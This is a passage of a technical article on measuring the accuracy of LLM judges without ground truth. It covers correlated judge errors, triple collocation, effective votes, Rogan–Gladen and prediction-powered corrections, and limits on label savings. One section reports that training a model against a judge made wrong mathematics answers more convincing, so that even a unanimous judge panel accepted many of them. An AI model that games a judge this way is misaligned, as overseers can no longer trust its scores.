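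Even a real gain does not prove that the judge was accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, models improved substantially although the rewards were a poor guide to correctness. To learn what a judge's labels contribute, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on the judge's labels and one on clinicians' labels, and have independent experts compare them. Abou Mrad and colleagues found no clinical study that had done this prospectively.

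## What agreement between instruments proves

Expert grading costs far more than adding another language model as a judge, and polysomnography costs far more than another sleep-tracking watch. Many developers therefore compare unverified instruments with one another and treat agreement as a sign that the readings are right. They can estimate the error rates of three instruments this way without a reference standard, but only if the errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth about a case is fixed, knowing one instrument's error doesn't help predict another's. Language models used as judges violate this assumption badly, and developers can't measure the size of the violation from the models' verdicts alone.

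### Why two instruments are not enough

Suppose two watches record how long many people sleep. Each watch's readings have a variance of 5, and the covariance between the two sets is 4. True sleep time might have a variance of 4, with each watch adding noise with a variance of 1. Or the first watch might be perfect, in which case true sleep time has a variance of 5 and the second watch registers only 0.8 units for each extra unit of sleep, with a noise variance of 1.8. Or the second watch might be perfect and the first faulty. All three explanations fit the numbers exactly, so recording more people would not help to choose between them.

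If both watches respond to sleep on the same scale and their errors are independent, only the explanation with equal noise remains possible, and two instruments are enough to estimate the noise. But a shared scale is a strong assumption, since the Verily watch registered only about 0.71 extra minutes for each extra minute of sleep.

### How three can be enough

Let t be the truth and let instrument i give the reading

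x_i = a_i + b_i·t + e_i,

where a_i is a constant offset, b_i is the instrument's scale and e_i is noise. If the noise is unrelated to the truth and to the other instruments' noise, two instruments' readings vary together only because the truth varies:

Cov(x1,x2) = b1·b2·Var(t),

and likewise for the other two pairs. Multiplying the two covariances that involve instrument 1 and dividing by the third cancels b2 and b3:

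Cov(x1,x2)·Cov(x1,x3)/Cov(x2,x3) = b1²·Var(t).

This is the part of instrument 1's variance that comes from the truth. The rest is noise, so

error variance of instrument 1 = Var(x1) − Cov(x1,x2)·Cov(x1,x3)/Cov(x2,x3).

Suppose the truth has a variance of 4, and three instruments on the same scale have error variances of 1, 1 and 4. Their readings have variances of 5, 5 and 8, and each pair has a covariance of 4. Using only the variances and covariances of the readings, the formula recovers the error variances, giving 5 − 4·4/4 = 1 for each of the first two instruments and 8 − 4·4/4 = 4 for the third.

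Several fields arrived at this idea. *On Estimating Precision of Measuring Instruments and Product Variability* (Grubbs, 1948) works out a version for instruments with the same scale and applies it to three observers who timed the burning of fuzes. Physicists who build very accurate clocks have no perfect clock to compare them with, so they compare three clocks in pairs, a method called the three-cornered hat. If the clocks' errors are independent, the variance of the difference between two clocks is the sum of their error variances, so the three pairs give three equations for the three unknown variances. Earth scientists use the formula above under the name *triple collocation*. Stoffelen introduced it in 1998 for wind speeds at sea, using buoys, satellite radar and a weather model.

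Independence is fairly plausible for the buoy and the radar, because the buoy measures the wind directly and the radar infers it from the roughness of the water. It would be less plausible for a weather model that had already used the satellite's data.

The method also cannot detect constant errors, because adding a constant to every reading leaves the variances and covariances unchanged. For example, it would miss the error if three watches each added 20 minutes to everyone's recorded sleep.

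### When two of the three share an error

Now suppose the first two instruments share part of their error. Each still has an error variance of 1, but 0.8 of it comes from a component that affects both, so their covariance rises from 4 to 4.8. The formula gives an error variance of 5 − 4.8·4/4 = 0.2 for each of them and 8 − 4·4/4.8 = 4.67 for the third.

| | True error variance | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if 1 and 2 share an error | Estimate if all three share it |
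|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Instrument 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Instrument 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.67 | 3.2 |

The two instruments that make the same mistakes look five times better than they are, while the independent instrument looks worse than it is. An analyst who weights instruments by the inverse of their estimated error variance would give each of the two about 23 times the weight of the third, when even four times would be too much.

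If all three instruments share an error, they all look more accurate than they are, because the formula treats the shared error as part of the true value. This would happen with three wrist trackers that all record lying still as sleep.

Correlated errors sometimes produce an impossible estimate. If the first two instruments have error variances of 0.5 and 2 and their errors have a covariance of 0.8, the estimated error variance for the first is 4.5 − 4.8 = −0.3, and no variance can be negative. But none of the estimates in the table looks suspicious. Three instruments supply six variances and covariances for six unknowns, so no equation is left to test the assumption that the errors are uncorrelated. A fourth instrument supplies extra equations that can expose some shared errors, though not an error common to all four.

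### Yes-or-no readings

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for categories. It works as follows:

1. Guess the truth about each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates against those guesses.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is for each case, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
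4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Three raters are just enough to estimate the share of items whose true answer is "yes" and two error rates for each rater, which makes seven unknowns. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. Two raters supply only three numbers for five unknowns. The analyst also has to assume that the raters do better than chance, because the same data would fit equally well if every true answer were reversed and every good rater were a bad one.

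*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate error rates with only two tests, by using two populations in which the disease is not equally common. This gives six numbers for six unknowns. But the method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, which may not be true. For example, the Huawei watch described earlier detected 97% of sleeping epochs in healthy people and 92% in patients with sleep apnea.

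The effect of shared errors is easiest to calculate when each judge errs equally often on right and wrong answers. Suppose three LLM judges are 90%, 90% and 80% accurate, with independent errors. The first two agree on 82% of answers, and each agrees with the third on 74%. Let s be twice the agreement rate minus one, which gives 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. Judge 1's accuracy a1 then follows from

2·a1 − 1 = √(s12·s13/s23) = √0.64 = 0.8,

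so a1 = 0.90, which is correct. Now suppose the first two judges are both wrong on 6% of answers instead of the 1% that independence implies. Their agreement rises to 92%. The same formula now rates them 96% accurate and the third judge 76%.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

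Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would converge on them too. The pattern across models is more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also had models judge one another, each using its own answers as the answer key. A judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake, so each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

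The strongest current models also share errors when they act as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

Some of that correlation may come from wrong labels. Suppose three judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of pairs, and the labels are wrong on another 4%. Each judge would appear about 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.46, because a wrong label usually makes all three judges look wrong together. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping labels at random hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges were only about 63% accurate, so a few wrong labels made little difference.

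Wrong labels are less likely to explain the correlated errors on the second dataset, which is about safety. The same three judges were 71% accurate on it, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. About a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce that correlation.

### Effective votes

A panel of judges usually decides by majority vote. If the judges are better than chance and err independently, a larger panel is more accurate, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. The usual measure of how far a real panel falls short is the *effective number of votes*. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. The panel therefore carries as much information as

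k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

In May 2026, Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The main task, MNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their own error rates but erred independently, the panel was right on about 94%.

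| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (the likelier of two explanations) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (the better of two answers) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A developer without trusted labels could not have identified the best judge in advance, so the relevant comparison is between the panel and an average judge. The panel was more accurate than the average judge, which scored 68% on MNLI across the nine judges.

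All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong 9% of the time. If their errors were independent, the rate would be about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

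The correct answer in the first three tasks was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, and the annotators often disagreed. If 55 chose "neutral" and 45 chose "contradiction", a judge that answered "contradiction" was marked wrong. If all nine judges read "contradiction" more broadly than the annotators did, this shared convention would look like a shared error. About half of the verdicts on items that all nine judges missed were "contradiction", which is some evidence that this happened.

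But contested items can explain only part of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes, and the figure on RewardBench, whose labels do not depend on a vote, was 2.0. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each MNLI item. These draws were correlated only because people found some items harder to agree on than others. The ten labels were worth 5.8 votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08, far below the judges' 0.39.

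Ignoring the correlation between judges' votes can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers, each with votes from ten judges. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the draws, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. These figures come from the worst of four categories. In mathematics, the two tests almost always agreed.

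### A panel that must be unanimous

A stricter panel accepts an answer only if every judge does. Zhou tried this on wrong mathematics answers that training against a judge had made more convincing. The panel, with one judge each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one training run and an average of 65% over three runs.

The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, mainly because training had made each judge so lenient towards them that requiring unanimity could not have helped much. Separately, the three judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of these answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would still have accepted about 47% (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Shared errors account for only about 84 of the 581 wrong answers the panel accepted. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward did not solve the problem either.

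### Why the verdicts alone cannot settle it

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, proved in June 2026 that without any limit on how judges' errors depend on one another, verdicts reveal nothing about the share of true positives. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose several judges label comments as toxic or not. Let θ be the share of comments that are truly toxic, and let p(u) be the share that receives the pattern of votes u, such as "yes, yes, no". Let q1(u) and q0(u) be the shares of toxic and harmless comments that receive that pattern. Then

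p(u) = θ·q1(u) + (1 − θ)·q0(u).

If q1 and q0 both equal p, the right-hand side becomes θ·p(u) + (1 − θ)·p(u), which is p(u), so the equation holds for every θ from 0 to 1. The data therefore fit any proportion of toxic comments, from none to all. Adding more judges or comments would not change this.

This proof constructs worlds in which the votes have nothing to do with toxicity. The belief that real judges are better than this is outside knowledge, and it has to be fairly specific to rule those worlds out. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that assuming toxic comments attract at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless ones isn't enough, because the numbers could still be equal.

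### Outside knowledge that restores bounds

Minimum values for one judge's sensitivity and specificity are enough to narrow the range. Suppose a judge flags a share w of all comments, and a trusted sample has shown that it catches at least a share a of toxic comments and clears at least a share b of harmless ones. The flagged comments include at least a·θ that are toxic, so θ cannot exceed w/a. They also include at most (1 − b)(1 − θ) harmless comments and at most θ toxic ones. Rearranging gives

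(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a.

In a set of 1,000 responses, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% as toxic, with a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871. These figures put the true share of toxic responses between 49.7% and 70.7%, however the judges' errors depend on one another. Experts had found 65.0% of the responses toxic. With cautious lower limits for sensitivity and specificity, the range widens to between 46.8% and 74.4%. Adding the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, with their own error rates, did not narrow the range.

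The verdicts are also less useful if the analyst keeps only how many models voted "toxic" on each response, not which ones. The range then widens to 34.8%–73.1%, because a vote from Claude 2, which caught only about a third of toxic responses, counts as much as one from GPT-4.

Knowing how often unanimous flags are correct can also help. The three models unanimously flagged 18.5% of the responses. If a trusted sample had shown that at least 90% of those are toxic, at least 16.7% of the whole set would be toxic.

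### Modelling the dependence

Instead of assuming that judges' errors are independent, statisticians can model how they are related. Suppose nine judges are each 80% accurate and right and wrong answers are equally common. Seven of the judges are copies of one model and vote to accept an answer, while two independent judges vote to reject it. If all nine votes are treated as independent, the odds that the answer is right are 4⁵ to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Counting the seven copies as one vote lowers that probability to 20%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves a similar result for a broader class of related judges by showing that assuming independence can favour the wrong label with near-certainty, even when the analyst knows each judge's accuracy.

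Yang and colleagues used a model that accounts for correlation between a judge's errors to predict how much it helps to ask the same judge several times and take a majority vote. On two datasets, its predictions were typically off by less than one percentage point, while predictions that assumed independent errors were off by 8 to 9. But the model's inputs, the judge's accuracy and the correlation between its errors, came from labeled data.

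Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tried to estimate judges' error rates without labels. They had seven models judge each of 250 answers ten times under three prompts. The ten verdicts were usually nearly identical, and on the main set of 150 answers they carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent verdicts. In a statistical model that assumes independence, this consistency counts as evidence of accuracy. That model's 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted missed the true value in all 42 settings.

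The proposed alternative gives every answer its own probability of acceptance and adds one number for the correlation. It usually needs at least five verdicts per answer, compared with three for the simpler model. On the main set, its intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, but their average width was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they mostly show that the verdicts provide little information. The method also assumes that the acceptance probabilities follow a particular family of curves and that the judge is better than chance. In the seven settings where the judge was no better than chance, the method tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

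Weights for combining judges' ratings can be useful even when they rest on a false assumption. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates each judge's reliability from ratings alone, assuming that judges are independent once an answer's quality is fixed. On three benchmarks, the weighted scores matched human ratings better than those of the other score-combining methods tested. Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's method lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% but raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. In both studies, human labels were needed to find out whether the weighting had helped.

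### Judges of different kinds

Choosing judges from different model families reduces shared errors only slightly. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it did not fall at all.

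Part of the explanation is that two models can accept the same false claim without any correlation. If they accept shares p1 and p2 of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)).

Diversity reduces only the second term. If a more distant model is also less accurate, the first term grows and can cancel the benefit.

Mixing strong and weak judges lowers the correlation much more. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Six leading models amounted to 1.9 effective votes, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves reached 93.3%. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three. Effective votes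 measure how much of the panel's error is redundant, and a judge can make independent errors by guessing. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) finds that weak judges do improve confidence estimates once they are weighted using a labeled sample.

A judge that works differently may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a similar classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The Decider is a retrained Qwen model, so it is more like an LLM judge than its output suggests.

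Rao and Callison-Burch point out that human raters may also have followed conventions that nobody wrote down. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower marks on average than people did. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from a shared, stricter reading of the scale.

A check is more likely to fail in different ways from the instrument it checks if the two use different evidence, as a buoy and a radar do. Other examples are running a program against tests and using polysomnography to check a wrist-worn sleep tracker.

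### What disagreement proves

Two judges can agree on every case and still share any number of errors. Disagreement is more informative, because if a question has one right answer and two judges give different ones, at least one of them is wrong. This holds whether or not their errors are independent. If the judges disagree on a share d of cases, their error rates add up to at least d, so at least one judge has an error rate of d/2 or more.

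In the audit of AI scribes described earlier, Claude Opus 5 found an error in 28% of the notes and GPT-5.5 found one in 55%, so they disagreed on at least 27% of the notes. If the instruction had one correct answer for each note, at least one judge was wrong on at least 13.5% of the notes, but the figures do not show which one.

Disagreement between judges can also show where to spend scarce expert time. When DeShong and colleagues screened five judges for their dental hygiene coach, one commercial judge flagged invented facts that none of the other four confirmed. Either that judge raised false alarms or the others missed something, and an expert could settle it by reading a few answers. DeShong and colleagues treat the screening only as a way to choose which judges experts should check.

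Asking two judges about pairs of claims, exactly one of which is true, can reveal errors even if the judges always agree. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so we can detect the error without knowing which claim is false. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

Suppose two models judge the same 100 pairs of contradictory claims, each with one true claim and one false one, and both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals a shared error. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, and the verdicts don't reveal that the claim both accepted is false. The check therefore shows that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs, but it gives no useful maximum.

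After a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", this check exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers in the experiments, depending on the dataset. On three of the four datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved a lower bound of 2% to 11%. The check works worst on models that have learned to answer consistently, because they can accept the false claim and reject the true one without contradicting themselves.

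## Correcting scores with a small verified sample

An LLM judge's error rates can't be determined from its verdicts alone, but a few hundred trusted labels can be used to estimate them. Suppose a judge marks 50,000 of a model's answers, and experts mark a random 200 of them. Evaluators can use this calibration sample to estimate how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, then correct the score on all 50,000. The correction applies only to the overall score and does not show which of the other 49,800 verdicts are wrong.

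"Positive" here means a correct answer, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If θ is the model's true accuracy, the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate becomes

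observed rate = (1 − specificity) + θJ.

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J.

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, J is 0.6. If it accepts 72% of the answers, the estimate is (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.70.

The raw score was only two points off, but the same judge would accept 42% of the answers from a model that is right 20% of the time, and 87% from one that is right 95% of the time. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work out the point at which raw scores go from too high to too low as true accuracy rises. For this judge, that point is a true accuracy of 75%.

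Dividing by J magnifies any mistake in the judge's estimated error rates. If the true accuracy is 70% and experts label 200 random answers, the corrected score has a 95% margin of error of about 8.2 points, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of answers. Averaging the 200 expert labels alone is more precise in this case, with a margin of 6.4 points.

Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the corrected score is more precise than the labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time to help, and at 85% it helps only with models that are right about half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met these conditions, but GPT-4.1-mini met them on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

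### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same labels. It has four steps:

1. The judge marks all the answers.
2. Experts mark a random sample of answers from the same model.
3. The statistician subtracts the judge's acceptance rate on the sample from the experts' rate.
4. The statistician adds this difference to the judge's acceptance rate on all the answers.

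Suppose the judge accepts 72% of all the answers. On the sample, it accepts 75%, while the experts accept 74%. The judge is one point too high on the sample, so the estimate is 72 − 1 = 71%. Starting from the experts' 74% gives the same result. The judge accepted three points more in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample was unusually favourable, so the estimate drops by three points to 71%.

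If the judge is poor, those three points are mostly noise. A refined version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample).

When the judge has marked far more answers than the experts have, setting λ = θ(1 − θ)J / (p(1 − p)) gives the most precise estimate, where θ is the true accuracy and p is the share of answers the judge accepts. If J is 0.6, the true accuracy is 70% and the judge accepts 72% of answers, λ is about 0.63. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the one given by the experts' labels alone.

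*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction is the same formula with λ = 1/J. Its weight is 1.67 when J is 0.6 and 10 when J is 0.1, so it gives more weight to worse judges. The table shows how this affects the 95% margin of error when the true accuracy is 70%, experts label 200 random answers and the judge marks a very large number. The weaker judge (J = 0.1) has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.3.

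| Method | Margin with J = 0.6 | Margin with J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.2 points | ±58 points |
| PPI | ±5.5 points | ±8.1 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±5.0 points | ±6.3 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that no method using only the labels and verdicts can beat PPI++ for yes-or-no labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends PPI to search engines, where people label individual documents but the score is for a whole page of results.

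Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over PPI: it can still work when the share of correct answers changes. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and an expert sample from a model that was right 70% of the time gave a PPI correction of −2 points. On harder questions, the model is right only 40% of the time, and the judge accepts 54% of its answers. The old PPI correction gives 52%, while Rogan–Gladen gives (0.54 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6 = 40%. This works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the harder questions.

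### Reusing one calibration sample for several models

Some models write more convincing wrong answers than others, and the judge's specificity is lower on those answers. A developer could measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct every model's score only if those rates carried over from one batch to another.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.70 | 0.65 |
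| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Share of answers the judge accepts | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Score corrected with A's error rates | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Score corrected with the model's own error rates | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Model A is better by five points, but the shared correction puts B ahead by almost seven. The raw scores already had B ahead by four points. Correcting two scores with the same error rates divides the gap between them by J, here 0.04 / 0.6, so a shared correction cannot change which model comes first unless J is negative. It also widens the margin of error by at least the same factor, so a wrong result looks larger but no more certain.

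Fiedler found this failure in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Two judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler took trusted labels from the answer key for a random third of the questions and estimated the models' accuracy on the rest. The shared correction used each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers.

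The last four columns of the table give Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, so a negative number means Qwen is ahead. For PPI++, Fiedler used labels from both models but kept the total number of labels the same as for the shared correction.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True lead | Raw scores | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
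| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
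| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a true lead of about 5 points for Gemma 3 into a deficit of 22 to 33 points, with intervals that excluded zero. The main reason was that sensitivity differed between the models. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Some of these rejections may not be mistakes in the ordinary sense, because the judges assessed the reasoning while the answer key covered only the final choice. A judge that rejected a correct choice because the reasoning was thin would be counted as wrong.

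Correcting each model's score with error rates specific to that model removed the confident wrong answer, but left an interval from −64 to +53 points with Mistral Large as the judge. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma 3's lead by about 10 points with either judge. Since PPI++ relies mainly on the trusted labels when J is low, the random third of the questions most likely happened to favor Gemma 3.

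The mathematics results are more worrying in practice because the error rates gave no clear warning. J was moderate and fairly similar for the two models, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points when the two were actually tied. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a difference as a warning sign. That requires trusted labels for every model, so reusing the correction saves much less labeling.

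### Errors that change with an agent's trajectory

A judge's error rates can differ between models even if it treats identical work the same way. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents, which complete tasks through a series of actions. A judge reads the record of those actions, called a trajectory, and decides whether the agent succeeded. The paper cites an analysis of web agents in which one judge, GPT-4o, recognised 88% of successes among the shortest third of trajectories and 36% among the longest. The paper does not rerun that analysis, and the long tasks may have differed in other ways too.

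Suppose a judge has those two sensitivities and always rejects 90% of failures. Half the successes in the calibration sample are short, so its average sensitivity is 62%. The first agent succeeds on 50% of its tasks, and four in five of its successes are short. The second succeeds on 60%, but four in five of its successes are long. The judge accepts about 44% of the first agent's trajectories and 32% of the second's. Applying the same correction to both agents gives scores of 65% and 42%, so the better agent appears 23 points worse.

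In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues gave the shared correction the judge's exact average error rates, but it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Its largest bias was 24.5 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time.

Measuring the error rates separately for each kind of trajectory helps but takes many labels. With trajectories sorted into 48 groups by length, task and tool use, 600 labels adequately covered only 21% of the agents' trajectories, and 4,800 covered 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that estimates the model's accuracy and the judge's error rates together and can let the error rates vary between kinds of output.

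A random human audit of each agent avoided the problem. The method works like PPI but can audit some cases with higher probability than others. It starts with a prediction for every case, based on the judge's verdict and the trajectory. For each audited case, it then adds the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the probability that the case was audited. If auditors check one case in ten, each difference is multiplied by ten. The largest bias was below 0.3 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. Because cases are selected at random, the method is valid even if the judge is poor or the model of its errors is wrong.

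### How many labels a judge can save

With PPI++ and an unlimited supply of verdicts, n trusted labels are as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. For the judge with a J of 0.6, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels are as informative as 320 without a judge.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove an upper limit on this gain. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at most halve the number of labels the developer needs. This limit holds for every unbiased method that uses labels from a random sample and yes-or-no verdicts.

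Suppose the model is right with probability b, which is at least one half. Before the judge marks an answer, the variance of its correctness is b(1 − b). Since the judge errs at least as often as the model, no rule for guessing correctness from the verdict beats guessing "right" every time, which is wrong with probability 1 − b. If the best guess for a given verdict is wrong with probability r, the remaining variance is r(1 − r), which is at least r/2 because r cannot exceed one half. Averaged over the verdicts, the remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2, which is at least half of the original b(1 − b).

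The gain in practice is often smaller. In tests on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found a gain above two with yes-or-no verdicts only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the gain sometimes came close to two but never reached it. The judge with a J of 0.6 is right about 84% of the time, while the model it judges is right 70% of the time. The limit therefore doesn't apply to this judge, but its gain is still only 1.6.

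The limit rises when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit goes from two to four. This might happen when the judge has a reliable reference answer, or when a developer uses a strong model to evaluate a small, cheap one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no also helps, though in the tests it did not raise the gain above two for the strongest models.

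Newer judges do not seem to have overcome the problem. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another, which gave 56 pairs of judge and model. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. PPI++ might have saved some labels in the other pairs, since it can give a poor judge little weight.

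Using GPT-5.5 to judge Llama 3.1 8B cut the number of labels needed by about a third, the best result of any pair. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but the correction needed four times as many labels as a random audit. About 81% of GPT-5.5's answers were right, so marking every answer correct would have been nearly as accurate.

Choi and colleagues also counted the cost of running the judge. In the six favourable pairs, using the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. A specialist's review of a medical note could easily cost more than that, but a crowd worker's label might not.

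### Which cases to check

If experts review only the cases a judge flags, or only those where two judges disagree, they can't tell how many errors both judges missed. These cases can still seem the best use of experts' time, since reviewing them does find errors.

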